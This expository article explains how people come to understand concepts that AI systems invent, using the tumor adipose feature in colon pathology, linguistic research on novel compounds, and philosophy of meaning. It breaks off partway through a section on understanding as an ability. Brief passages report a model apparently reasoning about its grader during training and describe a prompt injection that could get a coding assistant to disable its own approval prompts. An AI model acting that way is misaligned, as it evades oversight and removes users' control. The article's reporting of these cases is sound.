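# How humans understand concepts that AI systems have invented and named

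## What it means for an AI system to invent and name a concept

AI systems that learn from data, or from playing against themselves, form categories, relations and strategies that help them with their task. Many of these match ideas that people already have. A machine-invented concept is one that people did not already have in that form. A few such concepts have reached people, as a new word, a code number or a pattern of moves in a game. How people come to understand them is a question for psychology and philosophy as well as computer science. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from fields such as medicine, chess, Go and mathematics, where experts have tried to learn from machines.

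A well-documented case comes from colon cancer research. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a system to predict patients' survival from microscope slides without telling it what to look for. The facts doctors normally record, such as stage and grade, accounted for only 18% of the variation in its risk scores. To find what else influenced the scores, the team used a second model, which measures how alike two images are, to group small patches of the slides into 200 clusters. Cluster 72 had the highest average risk score, at 2.76, and the next highest was 0.97. Pathologists who examined its patches saw small clumps of abnormal tumor cells lying among fat (adipose tissue). *Learning from deep learning* (Wulczyn and Liu, 2023) recounts that the researchers therefore named it the "tumor adipose feature",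 or TAF.

A pathologist who hears only the name would know both words, but not how close the tumor must be to the fat or how much fat there must be. They might sensibly but wrongly guess that the name means the tumor has grown through the bowel wall into the fat outside, which doctors already record when they stage a cancer. Wulczyn and colleagues considered that reading, but it does not fit well, because TAF still predicted survival among patients whose tumors all fell in the same depth category. Can someone who has only the name or signal work out the concept behind it? If not, what else do they need to understand the concept as well as use it?

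### What counts as a concept

A concept here is a way of sorting cases that supports predictions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "a unit of knowledge" that must be useful for some task and leave out whatever is irrelevant. In the paper's example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, add a condition about cost. A new term has to pay for itself across a family of problems:

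cost of defining the term + length of all solutions that use it < length of all solutions without it

Suppose that spelling out the tumor pattern takes fifteen words and "TAF" counts as one. Defining the term and using it in one pathology report takes sixteen words, one more than spelling out the pattern, but using it in two reports takes seventeen words instead of thirty. Cao and Yang also require that the term make it possible to solve some problems that could not be solved before with the same amount of searching.

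Whether machines have concepts at all is in dispute. The abstract of the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points to patterns of success and failure in current models unlike those of any natural intelligence. Cao and Yang think current models mostly inherit their vocabulary from their training data. They allow for narrow exceptions such as DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring fragments of code into library functions and reuses them. Both objections concern abilities more demanding than sorting and predicting. A system can form a category that people lacked without judging that its vocabulary was too small.

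Even under the modest definition, it can be hard to say which system invented a concept. TAF's risk score came from the survival model. Its boundary came from the image-similarity model, which had learned from ordinary photographs, and from the researchers' choice of 200 clusters after trying numbers from 10 to 500. With a different number of clusters, the boundary would have been different.

### Machine knowledge, human knowledge and the overlap

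Schut and colleagues picture two overlapping circles. One circle, M, holds what the machine knows, and the other, H, holds what people know. That makes three regions:

- M ∩ H, which both know. Researchers have found traces of human chess ideas such as king safety inside chess programs.
- H − M, which only people know, such as the history of chess in the case of a program that has seen nothing but positions.
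- M − H, which only the machine knows. The usual example is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. It astonished expert commentators, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, hold that people have yet to understand the general idea behind it.

The machine-only region is interesting because people could learn from it. A program that diagnoses cancer better than doctors is already useful, but if doctors could learn the reasons for its diagnoses, they might apply them where the program has never been used. Schut and colleagues complain that most research has looked only at the overlap.

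Hewitt and colleagues doubt that humans and machines truly share many concepts. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it differs systematically from human sentiment, and they would rather give it a new word so that nobody assumes the two are the same. Learning a machine-only concept can also mean revising the concepts people already have. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes machine-derived concepts that contradict the relations people expect among their existing concepts.

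The border between machine-only and human concepts also moves. Around the time cluster 72 turned up, pathologists in Augsburg were describing a similar pattern they had found by eye, in which tumor cells touch fat cells with nothing in between. They named it SARIFA, for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas". Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* and found that they overlap largely but are different concepts. So humans were already discovering part of what looked machine-only, which is why the definition above includes the words "in that form".

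*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) raises the stronger possibility that language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Part of the argument is mathematical. Finite descriptions, whether in words, formulas or code, can be listed, so there are only countably many. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite set of internal states can be divided in two in uncountably many ways, so some divisions have no description. A real network has a finite number N of possible states, which can be divided in 2^N ways. Each division can be described in principle, but most descriptions would be far too long to use.

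This argument concerns possible divisions, nearly all of them arbitrary. It leaves open whether a trained model uses any that people could not describe, which Pierucci and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They add that research so far would tend to miss such cases because investigators usually start from a concept they already have, such as refusal or deception, and look for its trace in the model.

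### What reaches a person, and who named it

People may receive four different things when an AI system names a concept, and the pathology case has all of them. "Cluster 72" is an arbitrary signal, a name that gives no clue to its meaning. "Tumor adipose feature" is a descriptive name, made of known words that hint at its meaning. A name may also come with a definition, here "moderately to poorly differentiated tumor cells in close proximity to adipocytes" (fat cells), or with examples, such as fifty patches from the cluster.

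An acronym such as SARIFA is descriptive only to someone who knows what it stands for. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) now propose "tumour–adipocyte contact" as the clearer term. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a chess program that teaches a player an idea labeled "super_chess_37", a name that indicates little beyond the subject of chess. The player learns the idea from puzzles and by asking questions.

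It also matters who chose the name. DreamCoder creates its own library functions and calls them again later, so the system supplies both the function and the name it uses for it. Human researchers named TAF. Researchers also choose the new words they add to a language model's vocabulary, though training then gives those words their meaning for the model. Many machine concepts have no name. For example, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess ideas received example positions but no new vocabulary.

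In work on language models, a second model often names the concepts. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate components, called features. Training does not name these features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how a person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. This label passes if it predicts when the feature will be active. But a label can also pass if it describes something that merely tends to occur alongside the feature, and it may then fail when the data change.

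A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's internal state without first separating it into features. One adapted copy of the model turns the state into a few English phrases, and another tries to rebuild the state from those phrases. The reported versions recover roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the states. Šekrst and Geld object that this checks only whether the phrases are enough to identify the state. A wrong description could still identify it, just as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them. Names given by human researchers raise a similar doubt. The name "tumor adipose feature" describes what pathologists saw in the patches, which may not be what drove the survival model's score.

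### Levels of success

People can get a long way with a name before anyone finds out how much they have grasped. Five levels are worth keeping apart.

| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| Using the name acceptably | Say it in familiar situations without anyone objecting |
| Sorting new cases | Tell members from non-members among cases never seen before |
| Solving new problems | Reach a prediction, move or decision that nobody demonstrated |
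| Explaining why | Say what makes the concept work |
| Knowing the limits | Say where it stops working |

Working out a concept's structure well enough to sort new cases correctly is reconstruction. Rote use is using a name or copying a strategy correctly in familiar cases without grasping why it works or where it stops working. (Philosophers disagree about how much of the table understanding requires.)

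An invented example shows how the top two rows can differ. A warehouse program tags parcels K7 if they weigh over 10 kg and are bound for an upper floor, because those get dropped on the stairs. A new clerk sees ten tagged parcels, all heavy, and decides that K7 means "heavy". In an ordinary week, 20 of the 100 parcels that come through are heavy, and 19 of those go upstairs. The clerk calls all 20 K7, which is wrong for only one parcel in the 100, and nobody notices the mistake.

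Then a supervisor sets out 40 new parcels: 20 heavy ones for upper floors, 16 heavy ones for the ground floor and 4 light ones. The clerk calls 36 of them K7 and classifies 24 of the 40 correctly, or 60%. Tossing a coin would average 50%. This is a transfer test, which uses new cases so that nobody can pass by repeating the examples or phrases they learned.

Wulczyn and colleagues tested how well people could identify TAF. Five people studied 50 patches from the cluster, practiced on 50 more with feedback, and then judged 200 new ones, half of them TAF. The two pathologists scored 87.0% and 90.5%, and three colleagues who were not anatomic pathologists scored 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. These are good scores, but all five people belonged to the research team. They had also all seen examples, so the test cannot show whether the name helped.

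Someone could also do fairly well on this test while misunderstanding what TAF means. In their 2024 comparison, Reitsam and colleagues re-examined the same test patches and found tumor directly touching fat in 63 of the 100 TAF patches and in none of the others. Someone who took the name to mean "tumor touching fat" would therefore have scored 163 out of 200 (81.5%), only 11 patches fewer than the lowest-scoring actual participant. The 25 most typical TAF patches would not have revealed the mistake, because tumor touches fat in all of them.

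Two years later, pathologists used TAF to solve new problems. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues had two pathologists learn TAF from examples and score 258 cases from a hospital in Monza without knowing how the patients had fared. Patients with widespread TAF died at 1.87 times the rate of those with none, after adjustment for stage. The pathologists agreed on 90% of cases when classifying TAF as widespread or not, but on only 72% when using all four grades.

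Nobody can yet explain why the concept is predictive. Wulczyn and colleagues suggested that it may be linked to obesity or bowel inflammation, that fat cells may help the tumor, or that a ragged tumor edge may happen to look similar. L'Imperio and colleagues left the biology for later work. Since these pathologists could predict with the concept anyway, the rows of the table are not a strict sequence.

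Reitsam and colleagues found no significant link between TAF and worse survival when TAF appeared without direct contact between tumor and fat. That was about a third of 138 tumors, too few to rule out a modest effect. If the finding holds up, though, the machine's category includes a part that doesn't predict survival, and a person who learned the category perfectly would have learned to recognize that part too.

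### Why interpretability depends on this

Machine-written descriptions are now common in the audits researchers use to decide whether a model is fit for release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used such descriptions to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned one.

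An auditor can easily use a plain-English description of a model's internal state in acceptable ways without knowing what the state tracks. Šekrst and Geld discuss descriptions which report that a model believes it is being tested. The tool's developers checked these descriptions by comparing tests with real use, raising and lowering the internal state, and making prompts more realistic, and each time the measure moved as expected. But it would have moved the same way if the state tracked only artificial-sounding prompts or the layout typical of benchmarks. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need real requests that happen to be laid out like a benchmark and tests that look like everyday use.

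## How people work out the meaning of a new name

People usually guess what a new phrase means before someone explains it. One example is "meat proxy", which the programmer Simon Willison called an excellent new term in August 2026 in *54 posts tagged “definitions”*. Someone who hears only the name may think of a soy burger, which stands in for meat. Niklas Gruhn, who coined it, meant a person who pastes an AI system's output to colleagues without checking it. In English, the phrase can mean either a substitute for meat or a proxy made of meat, and the words alone don't show that Gruhn meant the second.

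Two bodies of work describe how people work out what a name like this means. Conceptual blending is a theory of how people build a new scene out of parts of other scenes, and its supporters argue for it mostly through worked examples. Conceptual combination is the process by which people build one concept out of two or more known ones, and researchers study it through experiments, usually with pairs of nouns.

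### Conceptual blending step by step

The theory's basic unit is the mental space, a small packet of ideas that a person puts together while thinking or talking. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier and the cognitive scientist Mark Turner often explain the theory with a boat race that never took place. In 1853 the clipper *Northern Light* sailed from San Francisco to Boston in 76 days and 8 hours. In 1993 two men in a modern catamaran tried to beat that record, and a sailing magazine reported that they were "barely maintaining a 4.5 day lead over the ghost of the clipper". Readers had no trouble with this. Fauconnier and Turner (2003), in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, break down what they did:

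1. **Input spaces.** The reader sets up one space for the 1853 voyage and another for the 1993 voyage, each with its boat, dates and daily positions.
2. **Generic space.** A third space holds what the voyages share, which is a boat sailing from San Francisco to Boston. It lets the reader match clipper with catamaran and one departure with the other.
3. **Selective projection.** The reader carries some of each voyage into a new space and leaves the rest. Both boats go in, along with the course and their progress along it. The 140 years between them stay out.
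4. **The blend.** The new space now holds two boats that left San Francisco on the same day.

The blend then gains structure that neither voyage had. Composition puts the two boats on one course, so that one can be ahead of the other. In completion, the reader fills in a familiar pattern from memory. Two boats on the same course at the same time look like a race, so the reader adds a leader, a possible winner and the tension of a close finish. In elaboration, the reader imagines how the scene continues, for example that the ghost catches up if the catamaran meets calm weather.

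The reader can also draw conclusions about the real voyages. A lead of 4.5 days means the catamaran took 4.5 fewer days than the clipper to sail from port to its current position. If it keeps that lead to the end, its whole voyage will take 71 days and 20 hours.

Readers of the magazine had two full stories to work with, but someone reading a new name has much less. Fauconnier and Turner discuss "land yacht" as a name for a large, luxurious car. The yacht corresponds to the car, the skipper to the driver, and the water to the land. The name mentions one item from each side, but "land" and "yacht" do not correspond to each other, so the reader has to work out the rest of the mapping. The reader also adds details such as leather seats and soft suspension from what they know about luxury cars. Neither word implies a car, and people also use "land yacht" for a wheeled vehicle with a sail.

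People sometimes need cultural knowledge to work out what a new name means. On a can of tuna, "dolphin-safe" means that the fishing crew took care not to harm dolphins. The same phrase could also describe divers whom dolphins protect, or a diving style that copies how dolphins dive. Shoppers choose the right meaning because they have heard that fishing can kill dolphins.

### Relations, properties and features of the whole

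Psychologists have asked the narrower question of how a reader finds the link between two nouns. There are two main kinds of interpretation, and "moon dust", an example from *Representational deficit or processing effect?*, allows both. A relation reading connects the two things, as in dust from the moon or dust made of moon. A property reading applies something true of the moon to the dust, as in dust with moon-like properties.

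Christina Gagné and Edward Shoben proposed in 1997 that readers interpret a two-noun name by choosing from a limited set of relations between the nouns, and that they think first of the relation they are most used to. "Chocolate" before another noun usually tells us what something is made of, so people take a "chocolate cat" to be a cat made of chocolate, although it could be a cat that eats it. Later work found that the second noun also matters and can outweigh this habit. Edward Wisniewski argued that readers also look for properties of the first noun that could apply to the second. A "snake mouse" might be a mouse that people feed to snakes, or a mouse with fangs.

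Combined concepts also have features that belong to neither part, which James Hampton studied in the 1980s. For example, people think of pet birds as living in cages, though they don't think this of pets or birds in general. Such features have at least two sources, memory and reasoning from the parts. People can remember seeing pet birds in cages, and they can work out that someone in a white jacket would be hard to see in a blizzard without ever having seen it happen.

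People usually have no remembered examples of a concept that an AI system has invented, so they can only reason from what the name brings to mind. Their success with a familiar name like "pet bird" may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will understand a new one, because they already know what pet birds are like.

### Experiments with new compounds

Benjamin and Schmidtke (2023), in *Conceptual combination during novel and existing compound word reading in context*, measured how much readers agree on the meaning of a compound they have never seen. They made 100 new compounds, such as "dogsong" and "lifegate", by recombining halves of existing ones, and compared them with 100 familiar compounds. Participants chose which of 16 relations best linked the two halves of each compound. A dogsong, for example, might be a song by a dog, about a dog or for a dog. Some participants saw the new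 words alone, and others read them in sentences, half of which offered a clue to the meaning. "They always forget to lock the lifegate after they close it" is more helpful than "They lost the lifegate so they have to buy a new one".

The measure of disagreement was entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of choices that went to each relation. It is zero if everyone chooses the same relation, 1 bit if choices split evenly between two, and 4 bits if they spread evenly over all 16.

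| How people saw the word | Familiar compounds | New compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.01 bits | 2.54 bits |
| In a sentence with little help | 1.38 bits | 1.61 bits |
| In a helpful sentence | 1.34 bits | 1.41 bits |

A score of 2.54 bits corresponds to an even split among nearly six relations, and 1.41 bits to an even split among fewer than three. In a helpful sentence, readers agreed about new words almost as much as about familiar ones.

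This agreement doesn't show that people interpreted the new words accurately, because the words had no correct meaning. After reading about a girl climbing up a "grassladder" in the yard, people chose "a ladder made of grass" 76% of the time. After a sentence about bringing one into the house later, they chose "a ladder for grass" 89% of the time. None of the relations chosen after the first sentence remained in the second set of results once the researchers dropped those that only one person chose. The less helpful sentence therefore produced stronger agreement. If a grassladder had been a real object with a definite use, at least one group would have mostly agreed on the wrong meaning.

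Eye movements show more precisely when readers have difficulty. Andrew Cohen and Adrian Staub (2014) ran three experiments using compounds that make little sense by themselves, such as "dictionary treatment". *An eye-tracking study of reading long and short novel and lexicalized compound words* (Hyönä, Pollatsek and colleagues, 2020) summarizes them. In each, the main measure was gaze duration, the total time a reader's eyes rest on a word before first leaving it.

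In Cohen and Staub's first experiment, readers' first look at the word "treatment" lasted 46 milliseconds longer in "dictionary treatment" than in "rough treatment". The difference was 51 milliseconds in the second experiment, which used an easier noun pair, "torture treatment", as the comparison. In the third, the preceding text explained the odd compound and included the word "treatment" itself, but readers still took 28 milliseconds longer. In all three experiments, a helpful context made no difference to this first look and eased reading only afterward.

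Cohen and Staub concluded that readers generate some default meaning from the nouns even when the context has already given them one. They measured gaze duration, which can indicate effort but not which meaning a reader settled on. An earlier University of Massachusetts thesis, *The Effect of Context on the Interpretation of Noun-Noun Combinations* (2008), came closer to showing this by having people write out their interpretations of the same kind of compound. The context sentences steered them toward particular interpretations.

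Context also takes time to help when it conflicts with the name. In an experiment by Brusnighan and Folk, also described by Hyönä and colleagues, people read about a party host who used a blender to mix each guest a "drinkblend" or, in another version, a "deskdoor". Both words were new, and readers spent well over 100 milliseconds longer on new words than on familiar ones, whatever the context. The mismatch showed up in rereading, where they spent about 200 milliseconds longer on "deskdoor" than on "drinkblend". So defining a badly chosen name before using it may help readers understand it, but doesn't stop them from first thinking of something else.

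### Clark and Clark's condition

The researchers in these experiments made their sentences helpful or unhelpful on purpose. In ordinary conversation, speakers have a responsibility to their hearers. Herbert Clark, in *Making Sense of Nonce Sense* (1983), imagines a friend named Max who sometimes creeps up behind people and strokes the backs of their legs with a teapot. One day another friend reports that Max "tried to teapot a policeman". No dictionary lists this verb. Clark would understand it at once because he knows about Max's habit, but a stranger who overheard it would not.

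In 1979, Eve Clark and Herbert Clark described when such a word is acceptable. The speaker must have good reason to believe that the listener can readily work out, on this occasion, one particular kind of situation from knowledge they share. The noun inside the new verb names one part of that situation (here, the instrument), and the rest of the sentence names other parts (Max and the policeman). Their condition was for verbs made from nouns, but they suggested that something similar governs other new uses of words.

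New noun compounds are a good case for studying how people work out the meaning of a new name. Hyönä and colleagues mention that during the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, Finnish writers coined *viruslinko*, roughly "virus blower", for the ski-resort bars where many people had caught the disease. The two nouns are too vague to identify the bars, but Finns who had been following the news in 2020 could be expected to know which ones were meant.

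In *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) argue that listeners often reach a single interpretation only because they assume the speaker chose words that would let them do so. For example, someone who hears "teapot" used as a verb can rule out many of the things one could do with a teapot by assuming that the speaker meant something the listener would understand.

When the assumption fails, the hearer does not always notice. Herbert Clark's examples come from a newspaper column by Erma Bombeck about her daughter's search for a roommate. "Our electric typewriter got married" makes no sense until the reader realizes that the "typewriter" is a roommate who owned one. A reader who misses this at least knows that something is wrong. "Stereos are a dime a dozen" meant that roommates with stereos are common, but a reader who sees the sentence by itself will think it is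 about stereos and not notice the mistake. Clark was describing how computer programs fail to analyze language, but people without the context fail in the same two ways.

Names that AI systems coin often break Clark and Clark's condition. For example, a coding agent might work through a large program for three hours, coin a phrase for a fault it finds, and then use that phrase in a summary for someone who saw none of the work. The phrase may describe the fault accurately, but the reader doesn't share the knowledge needed to interpret it.

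Training may make the names that AI systems coin harder to understand. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) suspect that training favors dense language over clear language, because developers increasingly reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where no person has to follow the wording. As a partial test, they trained a small model to turn structured data into sentences and penalized it for length. When they did not also penalize it for drifting from its original style, the model learned to drop the optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it trained on, whereas people keep or drop it depending on what follows. The experiment covered only optional words and a few other choices of grammar, so it supports a claim about coined names only indirectly.

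People also break the condition. Families and laboratories have many private names that baffle visitors. But a person speaking face to face can see that a visitor is puzzled and explain the name, and the visitor can usually guess which shared experience they lack. A model can meet the condition by defining the term when it first uses it.

### "Reader-patience budget"

Clark and colleagues open their paper with a deliberately convoluted sentence they wrote in the style of recent AI prose. The sentence describes such prose as "quietly eating its own reader-patience budget". It is a convenient example because its possible readings can be counted.

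Three nouns in a row group in two ways. The phrase could mean a budget of some kind connected with reader patience, or a patience budget connected in some way with a reader. Either grouping has two joins, and each join needs a relation. How many relations there are is a matter of dispute. Judith Levi argued in 1978 for a small inventory that would cover new compounds, and later psychologists worked with similar lists. The one that Benjamin and Schmidtke adapted from Gagné and Shoben has 16 entries, among them *for*, *has*, *made of*, *uses*, *causes* and *about*. Herbert Clark sided with linguists who denied that any such list could be complete, since a speaker can always rely on some new connection that the hearer happens to know about. The list still gives a rough count:

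| What the reader takes into account | Readings left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The three nouns alone | 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 | 9 |
| The hyphen, which ties "reader" to "patience" | 16 × 16 = 256 | 8 |
| Patience is something that a reader *has* | 16 | 4 |
| The sentence is "eating" the budget, so the budget is a supply that runs out | 2 (*made of* patience, *for* patience) | 1 |

The calculation in bits assumes that all the readings are equally likely. This exaggerates the difficulty, because no reader seriously considers a budget that causes patience. The last two readings also both mean that readers will put up with only so much before they give up on the sentence. Every step relied on something an ordinary reader already knows about patience, budgets or hyphens.

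In a programming session, a "reader" may be a component that reads files, and "patience" is a common name for the number of rounds a training program waits without improvement before it stops. A "reader-patience budget" could then be the number of times the file reader may try again. A manager who knows only the everyday senses of these words would settle on the everyday meaning and see no reason to ask, as with Bombeck's stereos.

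Longer names have many more possible readings, but they aren't necessarily harder to understand. The difficulty depends on how many of those readings the reader's knowledge can rule out. In one of the conversations that Clark and colleagues collected, Claude Sonnet 5 produced "horror movie soundtrack generator". Its four nouns can group in five ways and need three relations, which makes 5 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 20,480 readings. Most people understand it immediately, because they already treat "horror movie" as a unit and know that movies have soundtracks.

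Spelling out the relation between the words in a name saves the reader some of this work. In the eye-tracking study *Investigating the uniform information density hypothesis with complex nominal compounds*, people looked longer at the words after a dense noun compound than at those after a looser phrase with a preposition. The overall results were less clear than the researchers had expected.

An arbitrary name gives readers no nouns to group and no relation between nouns to choose. If they read that a sentence is "eating its own concept 23", they can infer from "eating" that concept 23 is something a sentence can use up, but the name doesn't help them work out what it is. It could be the page, the reader's goodwill or the writer's word limit.

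Yet readers of a code at least know they don't understand it. A descriptive name narrows the meanings they consider, even when it rules out the right one. This is a reason to take seriously Hewitt and colleagues' proposal to give a machine's version of sentiment a new word, even though the new word tells people less.

### First guesses that stick

A wrong first guess can become what a word means, if enough people make it and nobody corrects them. This has partly happened to "prompt injection", a term that people coined in 2022 on the model of "SQL injection", an attack that hides database commands in text a program should treat only as data. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. Willison describes one attack that could get GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to edit its own settings so that it no longer asked the user for approval.

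Someone who has never heard of SQL injection is likely to guess instead that prompt injection means typing a cunning prompt into a chatbot to make it break its rules. Many people now use the term that way. The guess is hard to correct because this attack and the one the term was coined for both involve prompts and misbehaving models, and the difference rarely matters in conversation. It matters when someone has to defend a system and watches only what the user types.

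Experts can have the same problem when someone gives a familiar word a new use. Armin Ronacher, a programmer whom Willison quotes, uses "reinforcement" to mean reminding an AI agent of its goals while it works. Experts would probably think first of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards.

When people coin a term, they usually publish a definition and others argue about it, so a reader who guessed wrongly from the name has something to check the guess against. In an account that Willison recommends, Margaret-Anne Storey explains "cognitive debt" by comparing a team's declining understanding of its own software with the better-known "technical debt" of messy code. She describes a student team that, by the seventh or eighth week of a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something, because nobody could explain why they had designed the program as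 they had. People argued about the meaning of "agent" for years before Willison wrote, in September 2025, that it might finally have a definition that enough people agreed on.

A phrase that a model coins in a single conversation has had none of this. Readers who don't ask what it means keep their first guess. A wrong guess affects only that reader unless the phrase spreads.

### What the theories predict

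Critics complain that blending theory predicts very little. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs objected in 2000 that it is a framework with no central hypothesis to test, and that studying finished interpretations is a doubtful way to find out how people arrived at them. "Land yacht" illustrates Gibbs's concern, because a blending theorist who is told what it means can draw the mapping just as easily for a luxury car as for a wheeled vehicle with a sail. David Ritchie argued in 2004 that simpler processes could explain many of the standard examples without four mental spaces.

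Fauconnier and Turner defend the theory by pointing to its governing principles, which favor some blends over others. For example, a good blend should hold together as one scene and let a person reconstruct the whole network from the blend alone. They also compare the making of meaning to the evolution of species, in which constant principles operate in a very rich environment. Biologists can't predict which species will appear next, but few people consider this a flaw in the theory of evolution.

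The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but biologists can test their principles in other ways, whereas these are hard to test. Most of them include the phrase "other things being equal", and Fauconnier and Turner accept that they often conflict but give no rule for which takes priority. They also concede that nothing in blending prevents "house boat" from meaning an ordinary boat that someone has put on land and moved into. People rule out that meaning because they already know about houseboats, but someone meeting a new name doesn't yet have the equivalent knowledge.

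The research on relations makes testable predictions. For instance, if possible relations compete, people should read a new compound more slowly when they disagree more about its meaning. Benjamin and Schmidtke found that people took 44 milliseconds longer to read the new compounds that divided readers most than those that divided them least. But readers chose the relation from a list of 16, so their choices could not show how they would interpret a connection that wasn't on the list.

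In both approaches, readers build the meaning of a name from what they already know. Completion draws on memory, relations draw on past compounds, and context points to things the reader can already recognize. A name can therefore point to a new combination of known parts, but it can't supply a part that the reader lacks. Someone who had never seen a car could work out a lot from "land" and "yacht", but would not work out the leather seats and quiet engine.

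The "tumor adipose feature" is a relatively easy case, because pathologists already know the concepts that make it up and lack only its exact boundary. A harder case would be a relation that a learning program invented for its own use and that matches nothing in everyday thought. Even the most carefully chosen English words could then only direct people to the closest thing they already know.

This suggests what to expect in experiments where people sort new cases knowing only the concept's name. If the concept recombines familiar parts, people given a descriptive name should sort more accurately than people given a code. If one of the parts is unfamiliar, people given the code should guess differently from one another, while those given the descriptive name should tend to make the same mistakes.

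## What separates understanding a concept from using its name

People use many names without working out what they cover, because they can rely on someone else who knows. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), gives elms and beeches as an example. Putnam could not tell the two trees apart and had the same idea of each, roughly a common tree that sheds its leaves. Yet when Putnam said "elm", the word referred only to elms. Since Putnam's ideas of the two trees were the same, the difference in what the words referred to had to come from other English speakers, some of whom can recognize an elm.

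Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few know how to test whether a ring is really gold. All of them need the word "gold", but only the last group needs to know how to do the test. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to run, and thought every language has words like this.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point from words to thoughts, using a story in three steps:

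1. A patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that it stiffens the joints, and one false belief, that it has spread to the thigh. A doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with the thigh.
2. Now imagine the same patient, with the same body and the same history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in the thigh.
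3. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, so the patient there has no beliefs about arthritis at all.

The two patients are internally alike and differ only in the people around them. So the first patient had the concept of arthritis despite misunderstanding it, because the community's use of the word determined what the patient's thoughts were about. According to *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (Greenberg, 2007), Burge convinced most philosophers that people can think with a concept they don't fully understand.

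By this standard, a machine-invented concept is easy to acquire. Suppose a hospital administrator reads "widespread TAF" (tumor adipose feature) in a report, thinks it means the patient is overweight, and would drop the idea if a pathologist objected. The administrator already has thoughts about the feature, even though most of them are wrong.

### When the only expert is a machine

The administrator can at least ask a pathologist. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic logs and many other sources, and finds a factor that fits no category people have. A red light flashes whenever the factor is present, and people start calling such cases "gloobish".

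Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of deferring to the machine for a word's meaning. In semantic deference, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its light flashes". Anyone can define a word this way, but they gain almost nothing by it, just as a person who knows no Greek would gain almost nothing by announcing that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means. In metasemantic deference, the machine determines which property the word stands for, and the word simply means that property. Putnam's "elm" works this way, since it means elm and not "whatever botanists call an elm". Only metasemantic deference would bring the machine's concept into human language.

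Cappelen and Dever doubt that people can defer to a machine about what a word means. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them as knowing more about the subject, and a machine may not know things in the required sense. They were more hopeful in their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argued there that if human experts can fix meanings, and AI systems can have contents of their own, little more is needed for artificial experts to fix meanings too.

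*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words need certain intentions behind them to mean anything, and that language models have no such intentions. One objection is that a model inherits its meanings from the people whose writing it learned from. The paper's answer draws on Saul Kripke, who held that borrowing a name from other people requires an intention to defer to them, which the paper holds that a model lacks.

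However, people may be able to give a name meaning even if the machine means nothing by it. Putnam also described how someone can introduce the word "water" by pointing to a glass and meaning any liquid of the same kind. The pathologists who named TAF did something similar with patches of tissue, and the machine only supplied the samples. But Putnam noted that pointing works only if the samples are what the speaker takes them to be, so pointing to a glass of gin would not define "water". The samples in a machine's cluster may not share a single nature, and the researchers' own choices partly determined TAF's boundary.

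Even if deferring to a machine does fix a word's meaning, the person deferring lacks something Burge's patient had, the chance to ask a doctor why arthritis affects only joints. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that depending on human experts is acceptable because somebody in the community still understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When no human understands what an AI system has produced, the community lacks such a person. Heidari and Mohseni consider this a problem even if AI systems are more accurate than scientists, because they think reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding. The argument is most convincing for a machine that only flashes a light. A system that answers questions might make up for the missing expert if people come to understand its answers.

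*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that people distinguish understanding from successful use because doing so helps them decide whom to trust and learn from. Someone who can only report when the light flashes can't tell when the light is wrong or teach anyone what it tracks. The paper adds that understanding tends toward simple principles because people have to demonstrate it and pass it on. A machine that has only had to predict well hasn't faced that pressure, so its concepts may be harder to teach.

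### Understanding as an ability

On another view, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it, and deferring to others can't replace those abilities. The philosopher Alison Hills has given the most explicit list of them, for the case of understanding why something is so.

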